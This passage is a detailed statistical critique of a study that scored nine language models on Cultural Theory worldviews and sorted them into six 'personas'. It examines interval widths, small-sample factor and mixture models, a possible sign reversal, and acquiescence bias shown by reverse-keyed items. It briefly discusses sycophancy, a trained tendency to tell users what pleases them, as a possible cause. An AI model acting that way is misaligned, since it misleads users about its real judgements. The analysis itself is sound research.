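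An average near 3 can also come from very different sets of answers. InternLM's interval for fatalism is so narrow that, if Li and colleagues calculated it across the 160 statements in the usual way, at least 85% of the ratings must have been exactly 3. Llama's average is also close to 3, but its interval is three times as wide, so its ratings must include a good deal of agreement and disagreement that roughly cancel out. For instance, they might show agreement that outside causes shape people's lives and disagreement that effort is pointless. Calling both models neutral about fate would miss this difference, and scores for the eight sub-dimensions would be a better guide.

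### Why the models endorse two rivals

Hierarchy and egalitarianism are opposed in Cultural Theory, yet all nine models average well above 3 on both. This may be because the statements themselves are not opposed. A person can want both clear rules at work and fair pay for everyone, and many of the hierarchy themes, such as order and responsibility, are fairly mild. The intervals give this explanation some support, since the hierarchy ratings vary more than the egalitarian ones in eight of the nine models. The models therefore probably accept some parts of hierarchy and reject others.

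A general habit of agreeing, perhaps encouraged by training, would also raise both scores.

On average, people in the Norwich survey also endorsed both hierarchical and egalitarian views. Endorsing both is a problem mainly because it makes it hard to label a model "hierarchical" or "egalitarian" from its scores. Questions that require a choice between the two would be more revealing, such as whether a team should let its most senior member settle a dispute or take a vote.

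### What the confidence intervals leave out

The intervals reflect how much a model's ratings vary from statement to statement. They show roughly how far its average might move with another 160 statements from the same hypothetical pool. They may be too narrow even for that, because each group of 20 statements shares a theme, so the 160 together carry less information than unrelated statements would.

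These figures don't show how much the results would change if the researchers ran the same questionnaire again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rating can change between runs. This affects a single rating much more than an average of 160. If half the ratings moved up or down by one point at random on a second run, the average would typically move by only about 0.06.

Rewording could distort the scores more, because it might shift many ratings in the same direction. A different prompt, or a scale with a label on every number, could do the same. Adding more statements would not cancel such a shift, and the published intervals don't account for it.

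Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran both checks on eight mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model ten runs of an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, then paraphrased all the items and repeated the exercise. The average scores changed by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the old and new scores correlated at 0.99.

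That is reassuring about the broad pattern, but a shift of the same relative size on the SWQ's narrower scale would be 0.12, about half the distance between the highest and lowest hierarchy scores. The SWQ might do better, since it has many more statements per scale, or worse, since its models' scores are closer together, and nobody has published a check that would settle which.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, knowledge, society and similar topics. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13% of the questions, while runs of two different models differed on 22%. The models do differ, but when two are compared on a single run each, a large part of the difference is variation that also occurs between runs of the same model.

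### Far apart compared with what

A gap of 0.25 might be large, even on a scale from 1 to 5, if people hardly differ on the same statements or if models that far apart give users very different advice. Li and colleagues report no human sample for the SWQ, so we can't tell from their figures whether the nine models differ less than nine neighbours would. The Norwich averages can't be used for this comparison, because a score of 3.7 on one set of statements is not equivalent to 3.7 on another.

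The questionnaire about whether the world is good and safe does have human scores for comparison. In a sample of 5,171 mostly American adults, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) ranged from 0.73 to 1.15 across the four scales. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that their eight models varied less than these people did, and that repeated runs of one model varied even less. The models' average was below the human average on all four scales.

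This makes it plausible that the SWQ models also have similar scores, but it doesn't establish that they do. Believing that the world is safe is different from wanting strong leaders, and five of the eight models might agree on one and disagree on the other.

Models might also differ by the country they come from. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a 36-item moral questionnaire to ten Chinese and ten American models, including five of the nine in the table, and compared their answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The questionnaire covers equality and authority, as well as care, loyalty, purity and reward in proportion to merit. All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones, and the Chinese models were no closer to the Chinese participants than the American models were.

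The SWQ scores are broadly consistent with that result. The four Chinese models average 3.57 on hierarchy, and the five American ones average 3.56. Three of the Chinese models (GLM, InternLM and Qwen) have the lowest scores on both egalitarianism and individualism, but the fourth, DeepSeek-V3, has the highest egalitarianism score of any model.

Haslett and colleagues first adjusted each respondent's ratings to average zero, so that a person or model that rates everything highly would not distort the comparison. This lets them compare priorities, such as whether someone puts equality above loyalty, but it removes the overall level of agreement, so we can't use their results to judge how many points of difference would count as large.

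### Agreement among models and among people

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared the two kinds of agreement more directly in *Carefully Considering Culture*. They used Cultural Consensus Theory, a method from anthropology for estimating how far a group shares one set of answers when no answer key exists. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to Douglas's theory.

The method begins by correlating every respondent's answers with every other respondent's. If one shared pattern of answers underlies the group, it will account for much of the agreement in the resulting matrix. The measure of consensus is

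$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_{r}\lambda_r}$$

where the $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, numbers that give the weight of each separate pattern in it, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. A value near 1 means that a single pattern explains nearly everything. Pothugunta and Lalor calculated it once for the models and once for the people, and subtracted the human figure from the models' figure. A positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than the people did.

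The questions came from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and covered 12 subjects in 10 countries. Ten models, including GPT-4o and two older Llamas, answered 146 questions under six wordings of the request, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. Nearly all the prompts asked how someone from a given country would answer, and one told the model to respond as a citizen of that country, so the answers were not meant to be the models' own.

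They also measured how often the models' shared answer matched people's, after rounding both to the nearest point on the scale. The table shows seven of the 12 subjects. The ethnically diverse countries are Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and the less diverse ones are Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

| Subject | Extra agreement among models, diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, less diverse countries | Matching answers, diverse countries | Matching answers, less diverse countries |
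|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | +0.23 | +0.12 | 80% | 88% |
| Science and technology | +0.20 | +0.15 | 36% | 48% |
| Religious values | +0.17 | +0.18 | 100% | 80% |
| Economic values | +0.14 | +0.08 | 28% | 32% |
| Social values and stereotypes | +0.04 | +0.07 | 61% | 63% |
| Happiness and well-being | −0.03 | −0.31 | 44% | 36% |
| Ethical values and norms | −0.10 | −0.22 | 34% | 50% |

The models' answers agreed with one another more than people's did on 10 of the 12 subjects in the diverse countries and on 8 in the less diverse ones. Averaged over all 12 subjects, agreement was higher among the models by 0.09 in the diverse countries but by only 0.01 in the less diverse ones. On ethical questions, people's answers agreed more than the models' did in both groups of countries. The results therefore don't support a general rule that models' answers are more alike than people's.

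Agreement among the models also did not reliably predict agreement with the human respondents. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than the respondents did, but their shared answer matched the human one less than half the time.

These figures probably overstate how much different models agree. The 60 sets of answers come from ten models, each asked in six ways, so some of the consensus is between answers from the same model. The task may also inflate agreement, because asking a model to imagine a typical Peruvian encourages a stereotyped answer, while 60 actual Peruvians would each give their own views. A more direct test of the worldview profiles would give the SWQ to a few hundred people and to current models answering for themselves, with several runs and wordings for each model.

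## Sorting models into six types from their scores

The nine profiles have the same shape and differ by a few tenths of a point. Li and colleagues nevertheless sorted the models into six "personas", with names like Disillusioned Egalitarian and Structured Institutionalist. Readers may well remember these types best, because a name is easier to remember than four averages. The types come from a long statistical procedure applied to only nine models.

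### From 32 averages to four factor scores

Each model enters the procedure as a list of 32 numbers, its average ratings on the 32 sub-dimensions, or themes. Averaging the eight themes of each worldview would simply give back the model's four overall scores. Li and colleagues rejected that shortcut because it treats every theme as equally informative and ignores measurement error. They used a factor model, which assumes that four unobserved quantities, one per worldview, lie behind the 32 averages:

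$$\mathbf{x}_i = \Lambda\boldsymbol{\eta}_i + \boldsymbol{\delta}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is model $i$'s list of 32 averages, $\boldsymbol{\eta}_i$ holds its four unobserved worldview values, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ is the part of each average that the worldviews don't explain. $\Lambda$ is a table of loadings. A loading is how much a theme's average rises when a worldview value rises by one unit, so a theme with a loading near zero is a weak indicator of that worldview.

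The loadings come from how themes vary together. If models that average high on obedience also average high on dependence on rules, both themes probably reflect the same unobserved quantity. Diagonally weighted least squares picks the loadings that best reproduce the observed covariances between themes, giving more weight to covariances that are estimated more precisely.

With the loadings in hand, a researcher can work back from a model's 32 averages to its four factor scores, which are estimates of its worldview values. Li and colleagues used a formula known as Bartlett's. If each theme loads on only one worldview, the formula reduces to

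$$\hat\eta = \frac{\sum_j (\lambda_j/\theta_j)\,x_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2/\theta_j}$$

where the sums run over the worldview's eight themes, $x_j$ is the model's average on theme $j$ (measured from the mean of all the models), $\lambda_j$ is the theme's loading and $\theta_j$ is the variance of its unexplained part. The score is a weighted sum in which themes with strong loadings and little noise count most.

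### From factor scores to groups

Four factor scores place each model at a point in a four-dimensional space. Li and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as draws from $K$ bell-shaped clouds:

$$p = \pi_1 \phi_1 + \pi_2 \phi_2 + \dots + \pi_K \phi_K$$

Here $p$ is the probability density at a given point, $\pi_k$ is the share of models in cloud $k$, and $\phi_k$ is the height of that cloud's bell curve at the point. The height depends on the cloud's centre and on its covariance matrix $\boldsymbol\Sigma_k$, which describes how wide the cloud is and in which directions it stretches. Fitting the mixture means finding the shares, centres and covariance matrices that make the observed points as probable as possible. Each model's group is the cloud it most probably belongs to.

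To choose the number of groups, Li and colleagues used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC}(K) = -2\mathcal{L}_K + m_K \ln N$$

$\mathcal{L}_K$ is the log-likelihood, which rises as the mixture fits the points better. $m_K$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is the number of models. Lower values are better, so an extra group has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters.

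The search tested two to six groups, and six scored best. Six was the largest number allowed, so seven or eight might have scored better. The search did not test a single group, so it could not have shown that the models form no distinct types.

### The six types

The table shows the centre of each group on the four factor scores, where zero is the average.

| Type | Members | Hierarchy | Egalitarianism | Individualism | Fatalism |
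|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Generalist | Gemma 3 27B | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Disillusioned Egalitarian | InternLM2.5 20B | −0.28 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Co-operative Optimist | Qwen2.5 72B, GLM-4 9B | −0.06 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Competitive Centrist | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Detached Analyst | Phi-4 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Structured Institutionalist | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.08 | −0.14 |

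Li and colleagues count a group's centre as high if it is 0.15 or more, low if it is −0.15 or less, and neutral otherwise. Only five of the 24 centres (six types on four worldviews) are high or low. The Calibrated Generalist, the Competitive Centrist and the Detached Analyst are neutral on all four worldviews. Neutral scores fit the names of the Generalist and the Analyst, but they don't support the description of the Competitive Centrist as someone who values "clear roles and effort". The Structured Institutionalist only just counts as high on hierarchy, with a centre of 0.152. The Co-operative Optimist has an above-average fatalism score, although its name suggests a low one.

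It's also unclear what 0.15 means. Li and colleagues describe the scores as standardised, which would normally give them a standard deviation of 1, but across the nine models it is below 0.2 on every worldview.

The four scores are also strongly correlated. Correlations calculated from the published scores are at least 0.7 in size, positive or negative, for every pair of worldviews. When the scores are rescaled to equal variance, a single dimension accounts for nearly 90% of the differences between the models. The order along that dimension is InternLM, GLM, Qwen, Phi-4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini. Models of the same type are always adjacent in this order, so the six types are consecutive segments of a single scale.

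Li and colleagues instead took the types as a sign that models have coherent worldviews "rather than simply interpolating across ideological spectrums". Interpolation would place the models along a single line.

### What nine models can support

Even in its simplest form, with each theme loading on one worldview, the factor model has 70 parameters: 32 loadings, 32 unexplained variances and six correlations between worldviews. It is fitted to 528 variances and covariances, all calculated from the same nine language models. Nine cases can differ from their average in at most eight independent directions, so at least 24 of the 32 themes are exact combinations of the others in this sample, and dropping one language model could change the loadings a great deal. Li and colleagues chose their estimation method for its robustness in small samples, but no method can recover information missing from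 the sample. They did not publish the loadings.

The problem is worse for the mixture model, which has 89 parameters to estimate from 36 numbers (four scores for each of nine models). Five parameters are for the six groups' shares (the sixth share follows because they add up to one), and 24 are the coordinates of the groups' centres. The other 60 come from the covariance matrices, since each group has four variances and six covariances.

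Constraining the covariance matrices would reduce the number of parameters. If all six groups shared one matrix, there would be 39, still more than the number of data points. If the shared matrix were also diagonal, there would be 33. Li and colleagues write a separate $\boldsymbol\Sigma_k$ for each group and state no constraints on these matrices.

Three of the six groups have a single member, and one case contains no information about how far a group's members typically lie from its centre. The fitting procedure doesn't leave the spread blank, though. It can put the centre exactly on the lone model and make the cloud as narrow as it likes. A bell curve always encloses the same total probability, so it gets taller as it gets narrower. With the same standard deviation $s$ in all four directions, its peak has height

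$$\frac{1}{4\pi^2 s^4}$$

The height is about 253 when $s$ is 0.1 and about 2.5 million when $s$ is 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in $s$ multiplies the height by 10,000 and adds 9.2 to the log-likelihood, and this can be repeated without limit. *Moment-based Uniform Deviation Bounds for k-means and Friends* (2013) states the general result that, with at least two Gaussians and two distinct points, the likelihood can become arbitrarily large.

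BIC does not prevent this. Each extra group adds 15 parameters and raises the penalty by 15 ln 9, or about 33, so the log-likelihood has to rise by about 16.5 to offset it. Shrinking the spread of a one-model group a hundredfold is enough. Unless something limits how far a group's spread can shrink, BIC can favour extra groups whether or not the models fall into types.

The two-member groups have the same problem, because two points lie on a line and have no spread in the other three directions. A group needs at least five members for its scores to determine a full covariance matrix in four dimensions, and none of the six groups has more than two.

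Statisticians know this problem well and have ways to avoid it. Scikit-learn's user guide *Gaussian mixture models* warns that too few points per group can produce solutions with infinite likelihood unless the user regularises the covariances, for example by adding a small constant to every variance. *Consistency for constrained maximum likelihood estimation and clustering* (2023) describes capping the ratio between the widest and narrowest directions across all the groups instead.

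Li and colleagues may have relied on a safeguard built into their software, but they don't report one. If they used one, the size of the constant or the cap would partly determine which number of groups gets the best BIC. They also don't report the BIC values, which would show how much better six groups scored than five.

### Factor scores that contradict the ratings

Problems with sample size make the types uncertain. Li and colleagues published both the factor scores and the models' average ratings, and comparing the two suggests that some of the labels are also wrong. The table lists the models from highest to lowest average egalitarianism rating.

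| Model | Egalitarianism, average rating | Egalitarianism, factor score | Hierarchy, average rating | Hierarchy, factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.56 | −0.16 | 3.62 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 | −0.11 | 3.69 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.51 | −0.12 | 3.64 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 4.47 | −0.01 | 3.59 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.42 | −0.14 | 3.44 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.41 | −0.09 | 3.44 | 0.16 |
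| GLM-4 9B | 4.34 | 0.16 | 3.66 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.23 | 0.24 | 3.46 | −0.03 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.22 | 0.25 | 3.53 | −0.28 |

InternLM, the "Disillusioned Egalitarian", agreed with the egalitarian statements less than any other model. The three models with the lowest average ratings have the three highest factor scores, and DeepSeek has the highest average rating and the lowest factor score.

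Across the nine models, the correlation between average rating and factor score is +0.97 for individualism, +0.68 for fatalism, +0.24 for hierarchy and −0.92 for egalitarianism. These are new calculations from the published figures.

The factor model is meant to weight the themes unequally, so some disagreement is expected, but unequal weights can't easily explain a correlation of −0.92. If a worldview's eight themes tend to rise and fall together, any weighted average with positive weights must correlate positively with the plain average.

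A reversed sign is a more likely cause. When the researcher fixes a factor's variance at 1, the model-implied covariance between two of its themes is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Reversing the sign of every loading leaves this product unchanged, because $(-\lambda_i)(-\lambda_j) = \lambda_i\lambda_j$. The factor model therefore fits the data equally well whether the factor represents egalitarianism or opposition to it, and the software may return either. Reversing the loadings also reverses the sign of every language model's Bartlett score.

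Tang, Boker and Tong (2024), in *Are the Signs of Factor Loadings Arbitrary in Confirmatory Factor Analysis?*, ran into this with the same estimation method. They reanalysed a depression questionnaire that 227 adolescents had answered at about 13 and again at about 16. At first all the loadings were positive. After they removed 12 people who had not completed the second round, every loading for age 13 turned negative but hardly changed in size. The first item's loading went from 0.772 to −0.773.

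The usual remedy is to fix one loading at 1, but this works only if the chosen item rises with the factor. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, fixing a loading that should have been negative gave the other loadings the wrong sign in all 500 datasets. They recommend choosing an item whose direction is clear from theory. Li and colleagues don't say how they fixed the sign, so a reversal remains a conjecture, and a mistake in preparing the scores could have had the same effect. The egalitarianism loadings would show whether the sign was reversed.

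A reversal would keep the same models grouped together, because flipping one axis doesn't change the distances between points, but it would change what the groups mean. InternLM would become the least egalitarian of the nine models, in line with its ratings, and the two Co-operative Optimists would be below average too. The "disillusioned" half of InternLM's label is also doubtful, because nearly all its ratings of the fatalist statements seem to have been exactly 3.

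Hierarchy needs another explanation because its correlation is weak rather than reversed. The loadings may be very uneven or mixed in sign, and with nine models they could be mostly noise. The Structured Institutionalist type combines GPT-4o, which has the highest average hierarchy rating, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ties for the lowest. GPT-4o's average ratings are closest to Llama's, differing by no more than 0.08 on any worldview, but Li and colleagues put Llama in a different type.

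### What a sound typology would need

The most obvious need is more models. Published advice on sample size for this family of methods varies widely. *Profiles of teacher–child interaction quality in groups of 3-year-old children* cites recommendations ranging from 500 cases down to 30 when the groups are very distinct. It also cites a minimum of 2^k cases for k variables, which would mean 16 models for four scores. But according to *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, Steinley and Brusco found that even with 1,000 cases, BIC and similar measures identified the right number of clusters only 42% of the time.

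Adding the other 19 models that answered the questionnaire would help less than adding 19 unrelated models, because they are related to the main nine. *MindShift* (2025) gave language models a clinical personality questionnaire and found that models with similar architectures and training had similar scores. Seven sizes of Qwen2.5 might therefore form a cluster only because they share an origin. A good sample would include models from many developers, with closely related models counted as partial repeats.

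Each model should also answer the questionnaire many times, under several wordings of the prompt. Two types are worth distinguishing only if their scores differ by more than those from repeated runs of the same model. Fifty runs of one model still provide data on only one model, though, and a mixture model fitted to all the runs together might find one cluster per language model.

Finally, the types should recur on statements that were not used to create them. With 20 statements per theme, a researcher could derive types from ten and check whether the other ten produce the same groups. This test would be informative even with nine models. Nine models can be divided into three pairs and three singles in 1,260 ways, so if both halves of the questionnaire produced the same three pairs, the match would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researcher would still need to fix the signs in advance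 and allow for the possibility that all the models form a single group.

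## How a habit of agreeing can pass for a worldview

Repeating the sorting on a second half of the questionnaire would not detect a habit of agreeing. If agreement raises the score on every statement, a model that agrees with most statements will score high on both halves, and the same types will appear twice for that reason alone. Psychologists usually guard against this with reverse-keyed items. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used such items to estimate how much of the difference between language models is response bias. They tested personality and risk questionnaires, not the SWQ, but their reasoning applies to any questionnaire with a graded scale.

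### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s answer to item $j$, and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale. The trait $\theta_i$ is on the same scale as the answers, so a neutral model has a trait of 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. The bias $b_i$ is positive for a model that leans towards the top of the scale and negative for one that leans towards the bottom. The last term is noise.

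Over many items the noise averages out, and each model has two expected means:

$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad\qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

$F_i$ is the mean answer to forward-keyed items and $R_i$ is the mean answer to reverse-keyed items, before any answers are flipped. An example with two invented models shows why both are needed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 3.0 | 3.6 |
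| Bias | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean on forward-keyed items | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Mean on reverse-keyed items | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Trait recovered from the half-difference, 3 + (F − R)/2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Bias recovered from the half-sum, (F + R)/2 − 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

If every item on a hierarchy scale were worded so that agreeing counted as support for hierarchy, both models would look mildly hierarchical. But Model A agrees just as readily that people should question their orders, so it doesn't lean either way.

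The two means also show what drives the differences within a large set of models. The trait enters them with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign, so their covariance across models is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of bias and trait. If models differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise together and the correlation is positive.

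Meyer and colleagues also assume that trait and bias are independent. Each mean then has variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and the correlation $\rho$ gives the share of the variation between models that is due to bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

A correlation of −1 means that bias accounts for none of the variation, 0 means half, and +1 means all of it. Bias can account for a large share because it varies a lot or because the trait hardly varies. If every developer trained its models towards the same agreeable manner, even small differences in bias would account for most of the remaining variation.

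### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that covers the Big Five traits. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Each model saw every item in a fresh conversation. The comparison group was an existing sample of 20,993 people.

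| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, models | Without five models that never varied their answer | Forward–reverse correlation, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items lowers the models' range only to about 78% to 87%. Two of those five, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, also answered the SWQ and may have helped raise its alpha.

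The bias was towards the top of the scale in some models and towards the bottom in others, so it was not always a habit of agreeing. For this reason, Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the user, explains it. A tendency to give flattering answers doesn't explain it either, because a model that presents itself as agreeable and calm will accept the flattering items and reject the unflattering ones, and the response model attributes that pattern to the trait rather than to bias.

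In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) also found a bias other than yea-saying. He gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no wording raised the number of answers for the second option, now expressed as "no", by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but his counts for questions of the form "Do you disagree that...?" suggest otherwise. In those questions, "no" stands for the first option. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times in the original wording but answered "no" only 1,476 times. The count also fell for the other four models. The yes/no wording seems to have made the models more likely to reject whatever the question proposed, at least for questions about legal texts that have right and wrong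 answers.

Personality tests may exaggerate the problem because many of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a social life. A model may disagree with both this item and a statement about preferring to stay at home because neither applies to it, but this counts as a bias towards disagreement in the calculation. Statements about how society should work are less open to this misreading, so the SWQ might be less affected.

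Larger models were only slightly less biased. Across the 46 open-weight models (1 billion to 70 billion parameters), the correlation between size and bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini available in spring 2026, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double it on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open-weight models, and ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

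### Reliability and profiles that depend on the items

A shared bias can raise a reliability statistic just as a shared trait can, and the response model shows how much this depends on the keying. After the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, bias raises the forward-keyed ones and lowers the flipped ones. With $k$ items, of which a proportion $p$ are reverse-keyed, the average covariance between two items works out as

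$$\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2\,\frac{k(1-2p)^2 - 1}{k-1}$$

With no reverse-keyed items, this is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so all of the bias counts as consistency. With equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items, the bias term becomes slightly negative, so only a real trait can make the items cohere.

Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five were the Big Five scales, and 24 came from a battery on attitudes to risk that included questionnaires and choices between lotteries. In models, instruments with a larger proportion of reverse-keyed items tended to have a lower average correlation between items, and the correlation between these two measures was −0.95. The relationship was weaker in people, at −0.41. For models, instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61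 and alphas between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments the average inter-item correlation was about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

The pattern held across ten ways of presenting the items and was almost the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. The forward–reverse correlations for personality barely changed when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without negation, so trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the pattern.

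SWQ items correlate with each other at about 0.53 on average, close to the 0.61 for instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, where bias produced most of the correlation. The SWQ figure is therefore no evidence against bias, though the similarity doesn't prove that bias produced it, because the statements and models differ.

Item selection affects the profile as well as its reliability. With a proportion $p$ of reverse-keyed items, a model's expected score is

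$$\theta + b(1 - 2p)$$

Model A from the example scores 3.6 on forward-keyed items alone, 3.0 on a balanced set and 2.4 on reverse-keyed items alone. A researcher could therefore describe the same model as mildly hierarchical, neutral or mildly anti-hierarchical, depending on which items they used.

Meyer and colleagues used the 14 instruments that had both kinds of item to build two profiles of each model, one from each kind. The average person's two profiles nearly matched, with an average absolute bias of 0.09. The models' biases ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, averaging 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. The bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality inventory (0.30), perhaps because training data contain more discussion of personality tests. If so, the bias on a new questionnaire such as the SWQ might be closer to that on the risk instruments.

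### When models answer as someone else

The results change when researchers ask a model to play a particular person. For *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including details such as age, education and job. The models then responded as those employees might to 68 items on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change.

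On two scales with both forward- and reverse-keyed items, answers to the two kinds of item correlated negatively in all 31 models checked, as they do in people. The models' net tendency to agree was also close to the employees', averaging 0.24 of a human standard deviation higher. The differences ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

This result is compatible with the 56-model study because the two correlations measure different things. Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, so differences in bias between models counted. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the employees that a single model played. If a model's bias stays the same across roles, it drops out of the covariance and leaves only the variation that the profiles introduced. The small difference in net agreement is better evidence that the bias can be modest, at least in recent models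 that receive a role and see all the items together.

The employees played by the models had another fault, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call over-coherence. Cronbach's alpha was higher than in the real employees for 79% of the comparisons between models and subscales. By a common criterion, 67% of the pairs of subscales were too closely correlated to count as separate, compared with 33% in the human data. The models also used less of the scale, giving fewer extreme answers and more at the midpoint. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the real employees.

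Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model reduces a profile to one impression, such as "hardworking", and answers everything to match, though they have not tested this. A model could similarly answer 20 statements on obedience and 20 on dependence on rules from a general impression of strictness, instead of responding to the separate themes. Balanced keying would not reveal this, because the answers would be consistent whichever way the statements were worded.

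*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024), an older study, shows how much a role can add. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4, a 57-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which arranges 19 values in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values opposite it, so someone who prizes independence usually gives conformity a low priority.

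Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times, mapped the correlations between values, and measured that map's distance from one based on 53,472 people. The distance was between 0.42 and 0.92 with the plain questionnaire. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 with a "Value Anchor", an instruction to answer as a person who holds one named value. With the anchor, the model rated the named value highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the opposite values lowest.

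So the models had learned how human values fit together, and could answer accordingly when given a starting point. This is evidence that they take the content of questionnaires into account. It doesn't show that a model has such values by default, since the plain prompt produced either almost no variation between runs or inconsistent answers about the same value. Rozen and colleagues concluded that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. Like their plain prompt, the basic SWQ prompt assigns no role.

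### Differences that bias does not explain

Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), whom Meyer and colleagues cite, are more optimistic about testing models without a role. They reported that personality inventories give reliable and valid measurements in language models, and that the personality carries over into the text a model generates. Meyer and colleagues reply that these reliability figures need checking against the keying of the items. The link with generated text is harder to dismiss, because a preference for one end of a rating scale would have no obvious effect on a story or an email.

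The best evidence for real differences comes from a simpler task. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models, including Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B from the SWQ's main nine, rate more than 100,000 words. Wulff also worked on the 56-model study. The models rated each word five times on qualities such as how concrete, exciting, moral or gendered it is. This let the researchers separate a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its response to each particular word.

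After removing each model's general bias and the ratings the models shared, an average of 16.9% of the variation came from models rating particular words differently. This share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. A model's peculiarities on one quality were also 1.7 to 3.4 times more predictable from its own peculiarities on the other 13 than from those of other models. Morality ratings, the closest to the subject of the SWQ, had an unusually large general bias.

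Models have individual patterns of judgement, but an average is a poor way to find them. This analysis defines these patterns as departures from a model's own general level, so they largely cancel out when averaged across many words. A worldview score averages 160 statements and could lose the same kind of information. Ratings of single statements, or the 32 theme averages, would preserve more of it. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns predict what a model does in other tasks.

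### Two readings of the SWQ scores

Li and colleagues did not tell GPT-4o to write reverse-keyed statements for the SWQ. If nearly all its statements are forward-keyed, each worldview score combines the trait with the model's bias toward agreeing. If some are reverse-keyed, the answers to them needed to be flipped, and Li and colleagues describe no such step. Without it, a model that rejects fatalism would raise its fatalism score by agreeing that ordinary people can change society.

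Each of the nine main models has an average between 3.63 and 3.82 across all four worldviews. Either a general tendency to agree or the broad appeal of the statements could produce averages this high.

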